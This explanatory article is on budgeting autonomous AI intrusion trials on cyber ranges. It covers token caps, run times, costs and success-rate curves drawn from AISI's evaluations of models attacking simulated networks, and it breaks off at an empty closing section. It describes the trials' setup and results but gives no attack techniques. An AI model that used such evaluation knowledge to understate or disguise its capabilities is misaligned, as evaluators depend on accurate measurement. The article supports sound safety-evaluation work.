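# How much time, compute and repetition AI intrusion trials on cyber ranges need

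## What is a multi-host intrusion trial, and what has to be budgeted?

A multi-host intrusion trial tests whether an AI model, working without human help, can break into a whole computer network. Evaluators build a simulated network, place the model on one machine with access to it, state an objective and let the model work until it succeeds or runs out of budget. The simulated network is called a cyber range. It connects several machines much as a company or factory would, so that people can practise or test attacks without touching real systems. Each machine on the range is a host. Most hosts are virtual machines, which are complete computers that exist only as software on a larger physical server.

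Cyber ranges existed before language-model agents, and training people is probably still their biggest market, according to Ghanem (2025) in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. He was speaking for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, often before release. AISI built its own ranges because it found few existing ones that suited its purpose. Many training ranges limit the player to a narrow set of moves to teach one weakness at a time, whereas an attack on a company network is open-ended.

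The practical difficulty is that an attempt, meaning one complete try by one agent on a fresh range, can take many hours. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the median attempt by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest range took 15.4 hours. Testers need several attempts to estimate how often a model would succeed, but they may have the model only briefly before its release.

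### How an attempt runs

A language model by itself only reads and writes text. To act on a network, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it instructions, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. The model and scaffold together form an agent, which works in a loop. The model reads its instructions and the record so far, then writes a command. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the record, so the model has slightly more to read before it writes the next command. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) describe a simple scaffold of this type in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. It gives the model a command shell and Python for tasks on a live system. They used it for mathematics, medicine and software, and added results from intrusion trials that AISI had run under nearly the same rules.

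Models process text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. The record of a long intrusion soon exceeds what a model can take in at once. McFadyen and colleagues handle this with compaction. Once the record passes 130,000 tokens, the model writes a summary that replaces the older turns. The attempt can then continue for as long as the budget allows, though a summary may omit a detail that matters hours later.

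The token budget is the most text an agent may use in one attempt. McFadyen and colleagues count everything the model reads and writes, including its intermediate reasoning, but not the tokens used by any second model that does the grading. The commands themselves may be a tiny part of the total, which is large because the model rereads the record of the attempt at every turn. A record of 100,000 tokens read a thousand times comes to 100 million tokens, which is the limit AISI sets for one run on its range The Last Ones.

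Trials differ in how much information the agent gets about its task. On the range Zero Energy, AISI gave the models only the objective. In the trials on The Last Ones that McFadyen and colleagues draw on, the scaffold reported whether the agent had completed the whole task but not partial progress, so the agent had to judge for itself whether it was on a useful path.

An attempt can end because the agent reaches the objective, because it hits a limit on tokens, turns (passes around the loop) or hours, or because something breaks. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that one run of GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy stopped early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem. AISI's headline result covers only completed runs, which is reasonable when the fault has nothing to do with the agent. But a slow attempt has more time to break, and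 if slow attempts are also more likely to fail, excluding broken runs overstates the model's success rate. The effect here is small because only one run in twelve broke.

McFadyen and colleagues warn that an agent may fail only because it ran out of budget, and that a cap on turns or time can be mistaken for the most the agent can do. A result of "not solved" is therefore incomplete without the limit that applied.

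### Why a network takes longer than a puzzle

AISI's earlier tests were mostly capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player finds a hidden string of text on a vulnerable server. They are easy to grade because a program only has to compare strings. According to Ghanem, they usually consist of a handful of containers (lightweight isolated environments that share one operating system) on a flat network, where every machine can reach every other and a quick scan shows the whole layout. A range has several operating systems and firewalls between its parts. The agent has to explore, back out of dead ends and use what it learns in one part of the network in another. Much of this work is dull, which is partly why puzzle designers leave it out.

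Even expert-level puzzles test skills in isolation, as AISI points out in its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, while real attacks chain dozens of steps across many hosts. Token budgets reflect this difference. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI limited each attempt at a single-skill task to 2.5 million tokens and each run on The Last Ones to 100 million. The gap is not always this large, since AISI has also given puzzles up to 50 million tokens.

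Evaluators divide an attack into steps, each an action or a result, so that they can score partial progress. On a range with a planned route, the steps depend on one another, which affects the budget in two ways.

A small chance of failure at each step can become a large one over a whole attack. If an agent had a 98% chance of getting through each of 32 steps, independently, it would finish the whole chain about 52% of the time. At 95% per step, it would finish about 19% of the time. These figures are illustrations rather than predictions, because real steps differ in difficulty and an agent can usually try again. The same compounding might also explain why results vary between attempts. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open benchmark from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, reports high variance from run to run, and agents that struggle with long chains of action after the first break-in.

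The other consequence is that an early failure leaves the later steps untested. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, whose parameters anyone can download, kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11 and then stalled, so its ability on many of the later steps is unmeasured. In a suite of 70 separate puzzles, an agent that fails one still attempts the other 69. AISI adds that a stall does not show whether the agent lacks the skill for that step or has lost track of a long plan. More attempts help if the agent sometimes gets past the step, but if it never does, they mostly repeat the same failure.

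### AISI's three ranges

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network, from first exploration to full takeover. It has about 20 hosts on 4 subnets (sections of a network with their own range of addresses) and a planned route of 32 steps. The agent starts with initial access, so the trial leaves out breaking in from outside, such as by tricking an employee into revealing a password. There are no active defenders or defensive tools, and the agent is not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI scores an attempt by the number of steps completed. McFadyen and colleagues call all 32 steps milestones, but AISI's own posts use that word only for a few major points along the route.

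AISI has published two estimates of how long a human expert would need. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* gives 14 hours, and AISI's later posts give about 20. Both estimates cover 32 steps. AISI's comparison of open and closed models uses the higher figure but gives neither the lower one nor a reason for the change. AISI may have re-estimated the same steps, altered the range, or counted work that the first estimate omitted.

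The discrepancy between the 14-hour and 20-hour estimates has little effect on the budget, because an agent's hours can't be derived from a human's. It matters when someone converts steps into expert time. The best run in the paper completed 22 of 32 steps, which the paper equates with roughly 6 of the 14 hours, so more than two-thirds of the steps made up less than half of the work. On the 20-hour estimate, the same run would represent 30% of the work if the additional six hours all belong to the last ten steps, and 60% if they all belong to the first 22. The step count is safer to quote, as long as nobody reads it as a percentage of the work.

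Cooling Tower, the industrial range, has a 7-step route to an industrial control system, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and valves. Evaluating such an attack takes more than checking whether the agent found a hidden string. Ghanem describes ranges that imitate the controllers attached to machinery, so that testers can check whether the agent affected those controllers. Cooling Tower has about a quarter as many steps as The Last Ones, but it seems harder. When AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, the model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Step counts from different ranges can't be compared directly, because evaluators decide where one step stops and the next begins.

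Zero Energy is the newest and hardest of the three. It represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review the security design. Its Windows machines belong to three Active Directory forests, for corporate, management and research use. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and permissions. A forest is its outermost unit and has its own administrators, so controlling one forest does not automatically give an attacker control of the next. The defences include a separate workstation for privileged administration, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated endpoint protection, which is software that detects and blocks malicious activity on the hosts.

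The agent starts on a machine with network access but no login for the company's systems. It aims to gain administrator control of the research domain, and it proves success by recovering the stored, scrambled form of the administrator's password.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that nobody planted a route to that objective. This makes the range more realistic but its failures harder to interpret. The designers of The Last Ones know a route exists because they built it, but if every model had failed on Zero Energy, evaluators could not have told whether the models were weak or the network was secure. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and that result became informative once the two Astra models had succeeded. Evaluators who do not know the route also cannot list all its steps in advance.

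The trial was easier than an attack on a well-run company. According to Help Net Security, the main reasons were that there was no security team or automated incident response, the models had their safeguards disabled, and an important group of Windows protections was switched off because it worked badly on nested virtual machines (virtual machines running inside other virtual machines). A router misconfiguration also let the models reach protected internal services directly, although AISI had meant them to compromise outward-facing hosts first. The trial's times and token counts are therefore for a shorter intrusion than AISI had designed. AISI plans to test starting points both outside and inside the network in the next version.

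### What has to be budgeted

Some of the work falls before any model arrives. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. An evaluator can spread that cost over every model that later runs on the range. Each new campaign then needs the following:

- Preparation of the agent. Evaluators call this elicitation: the search for the scaffold, instructions and settings under which a model performs at its best. AISI did little of it for the open-weight models and says that its setup probably underestimates them slightly.
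- The attempts themselves. Their cost depends on how many there are and how long each may run. The calendar time also depends on how many run in parallel, as a batch, on separate copies of the range.
- Resets. An agent may change settings, leave tools behind or crash a service, and a later agent on the same range would inherit all of it. A reset returns every host to the same known starting state.
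- Checking. Someone has to confirm that a success is real, that a failure is the agent's own and that the range behaved as intended. Ghanem describes scoring against fixed checkpoints, along with automatic graders that read the logs and summarise where agents got stuck, which helps when there are hundreds of runs.

For a campaign of *n* attempts with *k* copies of the range, a rough estimate of the calendar time is

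calendar time ≈ preparation + (*n* ÷ *k*, rounded up) × (reset + longest attempt in a batch) + checking

Twelve attempts of 15 hours each would take seven and a half days one after another, not counting resets, or 15 hours in parallel. If attempts vary in length and each batch must finish before the next starts, the time per batch depends on the longest attempt, not the median. Staff can check finished attempts while others run, so some checking time can overlap with running time.

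Running attempts in parallel on copies of a range takes fewer days but uses the same number of tokens and requires more machines. Ten simultaneous attempts on The Last Ones need about 200 hosts. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises concurrent ranges as a managed service, but a vendor's offer isn't evidence of how many copies a given evaluator has.

The campaign estimates a success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent reaches the final objective. The rate is reported with a 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates compatible with the observed attempts at that level. More attempts narrow the interval. Cost per success is the cost of all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number that succeeded. It is undefined when no attempt succeeds, and it exceeds the cost of a typical successful run whenever failed runs also cost money.

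The access window, the period in which outside testers can use a model before its release, limits how much of this work they can do. Ghanem says the window is often short, and that AISI collects as much information as it can and then writes up its assessment. Testers can build the range before the window opens, but they need the model itself to adapt the agent to it and to run the counted attempts.

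## How many tokens must an attempt be allowed before a failure counts?

A success rate measured under a token cap is a lower bound on the same agent's success rate with more tokens, because some attempts may have failed only because they ran out of tokens. The bound is looser when more of the failed attempts were still making progress when they stopped.

A token cap that is too low can greatly understate a model's success rate. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, using a median of 73.1 million tokens per run. A cap of 50 million would have turned at least half of those successes into failures.

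McFadyen and colleagues deal with this by drawing a curve instead of quoting one number. For each attempt they note the token count at which the agent first succeeded. The success rate at a budget of *t* tokens is then

S(*t*) = attempts that had succeeded by *t* tokens ÷ all attempts

One set of long attempts also gives the success rate at every smaller token budget, provided the agent doesn't know its limit and pace itself accordingly. An evaluator who has run ten attempts to 100 million tokens can count how many had succeeded by 10 million, without running ten more. The success rate can level off as the budget grows, but it never falls, because earlier successes still count. If it is still rising where the attempts stop, the score is a lower bound on what the agent could achieve with more tokens, as AISI's *More compute, more capability* points out.

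### How the tokens add up

Because the model rereads the record on every turn, the total grows much faster than the record itself. Suppose each turn adds 1,000 tokens of commands, output and reasoning. On turn 50 the model reads about 50,000 tokens and on turn 100 about 100,000. After *T* turns the total is

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + *T*) = 1,000 × *T*(*T* + 1) ÷ 2

This comes to 5 million tokens after 100 turns and 20 million after 200, so twice the turns use four times the tokens.

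Compaction, the replacement of old turns by a summary, ends this quadratic growth. With a threshold of 130,000 tokens, the first summary comes after 130 turns, by which time the agent has used 8.5 million tokens. If the summary is 10,000 tokens long, it takes another 120 turns and another 8.5 million tokens to reach the threshold again. From then on, each turn uses about 70,000 tokens on average. On these invented but plausible numbers, the usual caps allow the following:

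| Token cap | Turns before the attempt ends |
|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 70 |
| 10 million | about 175 |
| 50 million | about 720 |
| 100 million | about 1,440 |

A cap of 2.5 million tokens ends the attempt long before the first summary. By 100 million tokens, the agent has taken about 1,440 actions and added about 1.4 million tokens of new text. Nearly all the other tokens come from rereading earlier text.

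A cap on turns affects agents differently from a cap on tokens. An agent that prints a long log file uses up a token budget sooner but loses nothing under a turn limit. Results at "50 million tokens" and "1,000 turns" are therefore not interchangeable, although both count as large budgets.

### What larger budgets bought

The most direct evidence on ranges comes from *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, in which AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for the oldest model, GPT-4o, to 9.8 for the newest, Opus 4.6. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and AISI saw no plateau. The operator only had to let the agent continue to get these gains, which took no particular skill.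 On Cooling Tower, even the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7 steps.

The 59% is probably a relative increase in completed steps, not a rise of 59 percentage points. A 59% increase on 9.8 steps gives 15.6, close to the average of 16 that AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports for Opus 4.6 with budgets of up to 100 million tokens.

These averages rest on few attempts. In the same evaluation, AISI lists ten runs of up to 100 million tokens for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Sonnet 4.5 each had 15 runs up to 10 million but only 5 up to 100 million. When most runs drop out of an average at 10 million tokens, the average can change for reasons unrelated to the budget. GPT-4o had no runs beyond 10 million, so its results can't support a claim about larger budgets, though The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model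 to clear all cyberattack* describes the curves of older models like GPT-4o as flattening early.

Using a newer model can add as many steps as a tenfold increase in the token budget. Opus 4.6 completed about 6 more steps with 100 million tokens than with 10 million. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about two months after Opus 4.6, and the first version AISI tested averaged 22 steps with 100 million tokens, 6 more than Opus 4.6 with the same budget.

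The other main evidence comes from isolated cyber tasks. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published in March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular each ran part of their private test suites with unusually large budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. They compared models released in November 2025 with earlier ones. Older models had tended to plateau early because they lost track of their progress or could not recover from mistakes. The newer models productively used budgets 10 to 50 times larger than the field usually allowed.

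The model solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million, already a generous limit for a puzzle, would have recorded all of these tasks as beyond the model's ability.

The attempts were not expensive. At the 50-million limit, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and less than $60 at most. Irregular's averages ran from under $1 for easy challenges to $20 for medium and most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. But the $10 average is a poor guide to the cost of range attempts. AISI puts a 100-million-token range run at roughly $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so 50 million tokens would cost about $42. Unless the models in the puzzle study were much cheaper, most of its attempts must have ended well short of the cap, whereas an agent that keeps failing on a range may use its whole budget every time.

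AISI names three limitations. First, the results cover only cyber tasks. Second, the two organisations could not precisely separate the effects of the scaffold and the model, although comparisons on the same type of scaffold suggest that the model matters. Third, there were enough attempts to show that larger budgets help, but too few to estimate the true success rates precisely, so the curves and their plateaus could shift with more data. The 8% is uncertain for the same reason, since an agent that needed 40 million tokens to solve a task in one of a handful of attempts might have needed only 8 million in the next.

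### What each doubling buys

AISI found that success rates rise roughly with the logarithm of the token budget. Every doubling adds about the same number of percentage points:

success rate at *B* = success rate at *B*₀ + *b* × log₂(*B* ÷ *B*₀)

Here *B*₀ is a budget at which the evaluator already knows the success rate, and *b* is the number of percentage points gained each time the budget doubles. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. The success rate rises 25 points over 4.64 doublings (a 25-fold increase in budget), so *b* is 25 ÷ 4.64, or about 5.4 points. If each further doubling added the same amount, the model would reach 35% at 100 million tokens, 41% at 200 million and 50% at about 650 million.

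Each doubling of the token budget adds the same 5.4 points to the success rate but requires twice as many extra tokens as the doubling before it. Going from 2 to 4 million takes 2 million more tokens per attempt, while going from 50 to 100 million takes 50 million more. The gains must eventually shrink, since no success rate can exceed 100%.

A suite of many puzzles would behave like this if the puzzles' minimum budgets were spread fairly evenly from thousands of tokens to tens of millions, because each larger budget would be enough to solve more of them. But a range is a single task. The average number of steps completed can rise smoothly because different attempts get stuck in different places, while the share of attempts that reach the end stays at zero until the budget is large enough for a whole attack. An average of 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens does not mean that a few attempts in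 a hundred would finish at that budget.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

How much a whole attack needs seems to depend on how long it is. AISI compared the time a skilled human needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. The data covered 78 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. The relationship follows a power law:

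tokens needed = *c* × (human time)^*e*, with *e* between roughly 0.7 and 1.0

The constant *c* sets the scale. With these exponents, a task that takes a human twice as long needs 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens, and one that takes ten times as long needs 5 to 10 times as many.

AISI also gives a rule of thumb that a one-minute task needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. This is hard to reconcile with the exponent, because a 40-hour week has 2,400 minutes, so even with *e* = 1 a week-long task needs only 2,400 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. The week-long task would need a billion tokens only if the one-minute task used over 400,000. The exponent is the safer basis for a budget, though AISI had not yet published the full analysis behind it.

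The law describes the minimum number of tokens needed, because each point is the fewest tokens any agent used to solve a task. An evaluator who allows only that many should expect most attempts to fail. Tasks that no agent solved are left out, which probably excludes some of the tasks that need the most tokens and makes the trend look flatter than it is. Neither set of tasks includes cyber ranges.

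A study of mathematics problems found a similar pattern. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted a power law to the tokens that models generated per correct answer, using the times of the five fastest human solvers as the measure of difficulty. Most of the exponents were below 1. The figures aren't directly comparable with AISI's, because AISI also counts everything the model reads.

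Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues for separating the extra work a bigger task requires, from a machine as from a person, from the performance gained by letting a model think longer. Performance follows the human pattern up to a point and then levels off, after which each improvement needs more and more tokens. If an intrusion inherently requires 30 million tokens of work, a range evaluator who sets a cap of 10 million is testing a shorter task than intended.

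AISI reports that no model it tested could complete the range The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. An evaluator with 100 million tokens should not divide them into ten attempts of 10 million, since on this evidence all ten would fail. Three attempts of 33 million might produce a success, but they would leave the agent very few tokens to recover from a mistake.

McFadyen and colleagues tested this trade-off on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They compared ten short attempts with one long attempt that used the same total number of tokens, to see which was more likely to produce at least one success. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of academic questions, ten short attempts did better once the total reached about 219,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, where the agent works on real software over many turns, they did better only above a threshold somewhere between 23 and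 30 million tokens. Some of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts even at the largest total tested. Cyber ranges resemble the software tasks far more than the exam questions.

Newer models may have lowered the 30-million figure. McFadyen and colleagues' data on The Last Ones cover five models, the most recent being Mythos Preview. Later models finish more reliably. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that the best models had solved the range in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved it in one of ten attempts within 100 million tokens. The assessment does not give the number of tokens used in any of the successful attempts.

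The lowest published figure, 30 million tokens, may be out of date. McFadyen and colleagues found that on four of six benchmarks, newer models needed fewer output tokens for tasks they could solve, with one of the largest effects on capture-the-flag tasks. A single success with fewer tokens would lower the minimum, and no later failure could raise it. But AISI notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite, so a success with fewer tokens on this range isn't guaranteed.

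### Where more tokens stop helping

A larger token budget barely improves scores on some tasks. McFadyen and colleagues gave models up to 10 million tokens on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that evaluators usually run with about 16,000, and the average score rose by only 0.3 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, raising the budget from 16 to 30 million tokens also added just 0.3 percentage points. In 92–100% of the unsolved attempts on HealthBench, SWE-Bench Pro and the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, the evaluators' software stopped the agent because it kept submitting essentially the same answer, not because it had run out of tokens.

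AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. Intrusion fits this well, because an agent can test whether a stolen password opens the next machine. But returns diminish even for intrusion. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens in every release period it examines. AISI also cites METR results suggesting that gains at high budgets may not continue on all software tasks.

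McFadyen and colleagues found that two of five models, Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview, had also levelled off on The Last Ones by 100 million tokens, while the other three were still improving. They call a curve flat if it rises by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens over the last doubling of the budget. A doubling is 0.3 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so the average on a flat curve rises by less than 0.3 points. With five attempts of 32 steps each, one extra step in one attempt would add 0.6 points. "Flat" therefore means that the average did not rise by even one step in one attempt between 50 and 100 million tokens.

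McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the two models probably levelled off for opposite reasons. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, whereas Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps, and an attempt that has completed them all can't improve further. AISI had earlier reported that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, but that result came from an older version of the model and a different set of attempts. With five attempts per model, I wouldn't read much into either result.

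A stall well before the token limit is better evidence of inability than a failure at the limit. GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 of The Last Ones, probably well before the 100 million tokens AISI allowed it. On average, it had reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. More tokens under the same setup would probably have helped little, though a different scaffold might have helped.

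### Choosing the cap

Irregular proposes using cost per success to choose the token cap. With a very low cap, few or no attempts succeed, so the cost per success is high. As the cap rises, more attempts succeed and the cost per success falls. Beyond some point it rises again, because the extra tokens mostly go to agents that have made a fatal mistake or are stuck on a problem they can't solve. AISI reports that both organisations saw this pattern on their difficult challenges, and suggests setting the cap where the cost per success is lowest.

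In an invented example, four of ten attempts on a range succeed, at 35, 45, 60 and 95 million tokens, and the other six would never succeed. An attempt stops using tokens when it succeeds, while every other attempt runs to the token cap.

| Cap (millions of tokens) | Successes | Tokens used by all ten attempts (millions) | Tokens per success (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 300 | undefined |
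| 35 | 1 | 350 | 350 |
| 45 | 2 | 440 | 220 |
| 60 | 3 | 560 | 187 |
| 80 | 3 | 700 | 233 |
| 95 | 4 | 805 | 201 |

Raising the cap lowers the average number of tokens used per success as long as each additional success takes fewer tokens than the average so far. Going from 45 to 60 million uses 120 million more tokens for one more success, which is below the previous average of 220 million. Going from 60 to 95 million uses 245 million more for one more success, which is above the average of 187 million at the 60 million cap. A cap of 60 million therefore uses the fewest tokens per success, but the agent succeeds in 30% of attempts at that cap, compared with 40% at 95 million.

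I think this makes the dip useful for estimating where an attacker who can retry freely should give up on an attempt and start again, but a poor guide for safety evaluations. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model can complete the attack at all should accept some unproductive tokens to catch the late successes. The rule also doesn't help when every attempt fails, which is when the evaluator needs to know whether the failures count, because the cost per success is then undefined at every cap. Finding the dip also requires running some attempts well past it.

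A low cap can still be right for comparing models over time. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens on its isolated cyber tasks because, without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't estimate the task length at which they start to fail. However, the cap itself causes some failures. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks under the cap, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

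The token cap has a large effect on estimates of what models can do. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, AISI estimates that the most capable models succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take a human about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, it estimates the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it exceeds the longest task in the suite, which took 12 hours as of AISI's earlier analysis, but that alone doesn't explain such a large gap.

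A failure is evidence of inability only if the cap is well above the fewest tokens known to have produced a success and the agent stopped making progress before reaching the cap. On The Last Ones, a cap of 10 million tokens is too low to meet the first condition. A cap of 100 million meets it, at more than three times the published minimum, so evaluators then need to check whether the agent completed any new steps in the second half of the budget. If it did, the result is only a lower bound on the agent's ability. On a new range, evaluators have no earlier success to compare with, so they have to rely on progress alone or estimate the minimum from human time. AISI is working on a definition of a "minimum informative budget" that tests whether increasing the budget still lets a model reach harder tasks.

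Agents can keep making progress beyond 100 million tokens, too. AISI notes that one recent model got further than its predecessors on MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI in which agents recreate existing programs, by using as much as 1 billion tokens. Readers of published results often can't apply any of these checks, because evaluators don't report the limits. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that report results on their five non-cyber benchmarks and found that 42 gave no token limit and 57 gave no turn limit.

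## How long does one attempt take, and what does it cost?

One attempt can take most of a day or longer at the token budgets that ranges need. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security. The older GPT-6 Astra's median attempt took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in tokens, according to Engadget.

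Some headlines used the fastest time, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that it comes from the model's single best run. A five-hour limit would have cut off all twelve attempts. Thesis9 also objects to coverage that set the model's five hours against the five months AISI spent on the range, because that compares passing a test with building it. None of these accounts gives the time a human expert would need on Zero Energy, so they don't show whether the model was faster than a person.

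Help Net Security and Thesis9 don't say how long the longest attempt took, which would determine the length of a batch. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* dates GPT-6.2 Astra's tests to 10–13 November, so the model's longest attempt can't have exceeded four days, which is still more than six times the median.

The medians also cover only successful runs. Mathur calls the dollar figures AISI's estimates per successful run. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9 reports AISI's view that it might have with more time, more tokens or different prompting, but the press accounts don't say how long its attempts ran or where they stopped. An evaluator who expects failures should budget for attempts that run to the cap, which may cost far more than the Astra medians.

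### Tokens and dollars per hour

Dividing GPT-6.2 Astra's medians gives some rough rates:

73.1 million tokens ÷ 15.4 hours ≈ 4.7 million tokens per hour

$168 ÷ 73.1 million tokens ≈ $2.30 per million tokens

$168 ÷ 15.4 hours ≈ $10.90 per hour

At these rates, an attempt that used its full cap of 100 million tokens and failed would take about 21 hours and cost $230. With a cap of 200 million, it would take 42 hours and cost $460.

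The median hours, tokens and price may come from different attempts, so these rates may not describe any real attempt. Suppose three attempts took 10, 15 and 30 hours and used 90, 50 and 70 million tokens. Dividing the median tokens (70 million) by the median time (15 hours) gives 4.7 million tokens per hour. But the three attempts ran at 9, 3.3 and 2.3 million per hour, so the median rate was 3.3 million. Measuring how far off the Zero Energy rates are would require figures for each attempt.

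Medians are also a poor basis for estimating a total, because a few very long attempts could raise the average cost well above the median. Twelve attempts at the median of $168 would cost about $2,000, but the actual total could be much higher.

Another model or scaffold could have a very different price per million tokens, because the $2.30 probably averages three prices. Providers usually charge most for text the model writes, less for new text it reads, and least for cached input, which is text the provider has already processed and stored from an earlier turn. An agent rereads its record every turn, so most of its tokens are probably cached input. With invented prices of $1 per million for cached input, $10 for new input and $50 for output, a million tokens could break down like this:

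| | Cached input | New input | Output | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that writes little | 970,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | $1.67 |
| Agent that writes twice as much | 960,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | $2.16 |

The second agent costs 29% more for the same number of tokens, although only 2% of its tokens are output. Waiting can also raise the cost, because providers typically keep cached text for a limited time. If a scan outlasts the cache, the model has to read its whole record again as new input.

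Diario TI specifies that the $168 is based on public API prices, which a developer would pay to use the model through OpenAI's paid interface. AISI may have paid a different amount, since it tested the model before release, and the figure doesn't show what the computation cost OpenAI. A later price change would alter the dollar figure but not the number of tokens or hours.

### Hours on other ranges

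Published run times for other ranges are scarcer. Bowley, in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, cites two figures from AISI's paper on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. Opus 4.6's best attempt on The Last Ones with 100 million tokens took around 10 hours and cost about $80. AISI estimates that this 22-step run would take an expert roughly 6 hours, less time than the model took.

| Attempt | Hours | Tokens (millions) | Price | Price per hour |
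|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, median | 15.4 | 73.1 | $168 | $10.90 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, fastest | 5.3 | – | about $50 | about $9.40 |
| GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, median | 42.6 | – | $429 | $10.10 |
| Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones, best | about 10 | about 100 | about $80 | about $8 |

Opus 4.6 used about 10 million tokens per hour, twice GPT-6.2 Astra's rate, but each token cost about a third as much. These differences nearly cancelled out, so all four attempts cost between $8 and $11 an hour. The similar hourly cost is partly a coincidence of prices and wouldn't hold for a much cheaper model.

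The similar hourly prices suggest that GPT-6 Astra took longer mainly because it did more, not because it generated text more slowly. If it also cost $2.30 per million tokens, its $429 would have paid for about 187 million tokens, or 4.4 million per hour, close to the newer model's rate. That assumption may be wrong, since the models may have different prices or write different amounts.

The same conversion gives about 22 million tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt. That is below AISI's 30-million minimum for The Last Ones, an easier range. If the estimate is roughly right, a new model can need fewer tokens than the minimum measured with older models, even on a harder range.

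AISI's comparison of open-weight and closed models gives prices and token counts for The Last Ones but not run times. If the models ran at 4.7 to 10 million tokens per hour, 100 million tokens would take 10 to 21 hours. An open-weight model could be faster or slower than that, because its speed depends on its host and hardware.

At the developers' advertised prices, an attempt using the full 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open-weight models. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosting companies and warns that real compute costs may differ. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 for a little over half the price. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about one-seventieth as much as Opus 4.5, but it didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models.

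These are prices per attempt, not per success, so they don't show which model would be cheapest for an attacker. They also hold the number of tokens fixed, although models differ in how many they need for the same work. On isolated tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, which is 40% of Opus 4.6's $15.17, compared with 54% on the range. If the mix of cached, new and output tokens was similar in both settings, GLM-5.2 needed about a quarter fewer tokens per solved task than Opus 4.6. The same calculation suggests that DeepSeek V4-Pro needed about 60% more tokens than Opus 4.5, but its tokens are so much cheaper that it cost $0.28 per task, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

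### Where the hours go

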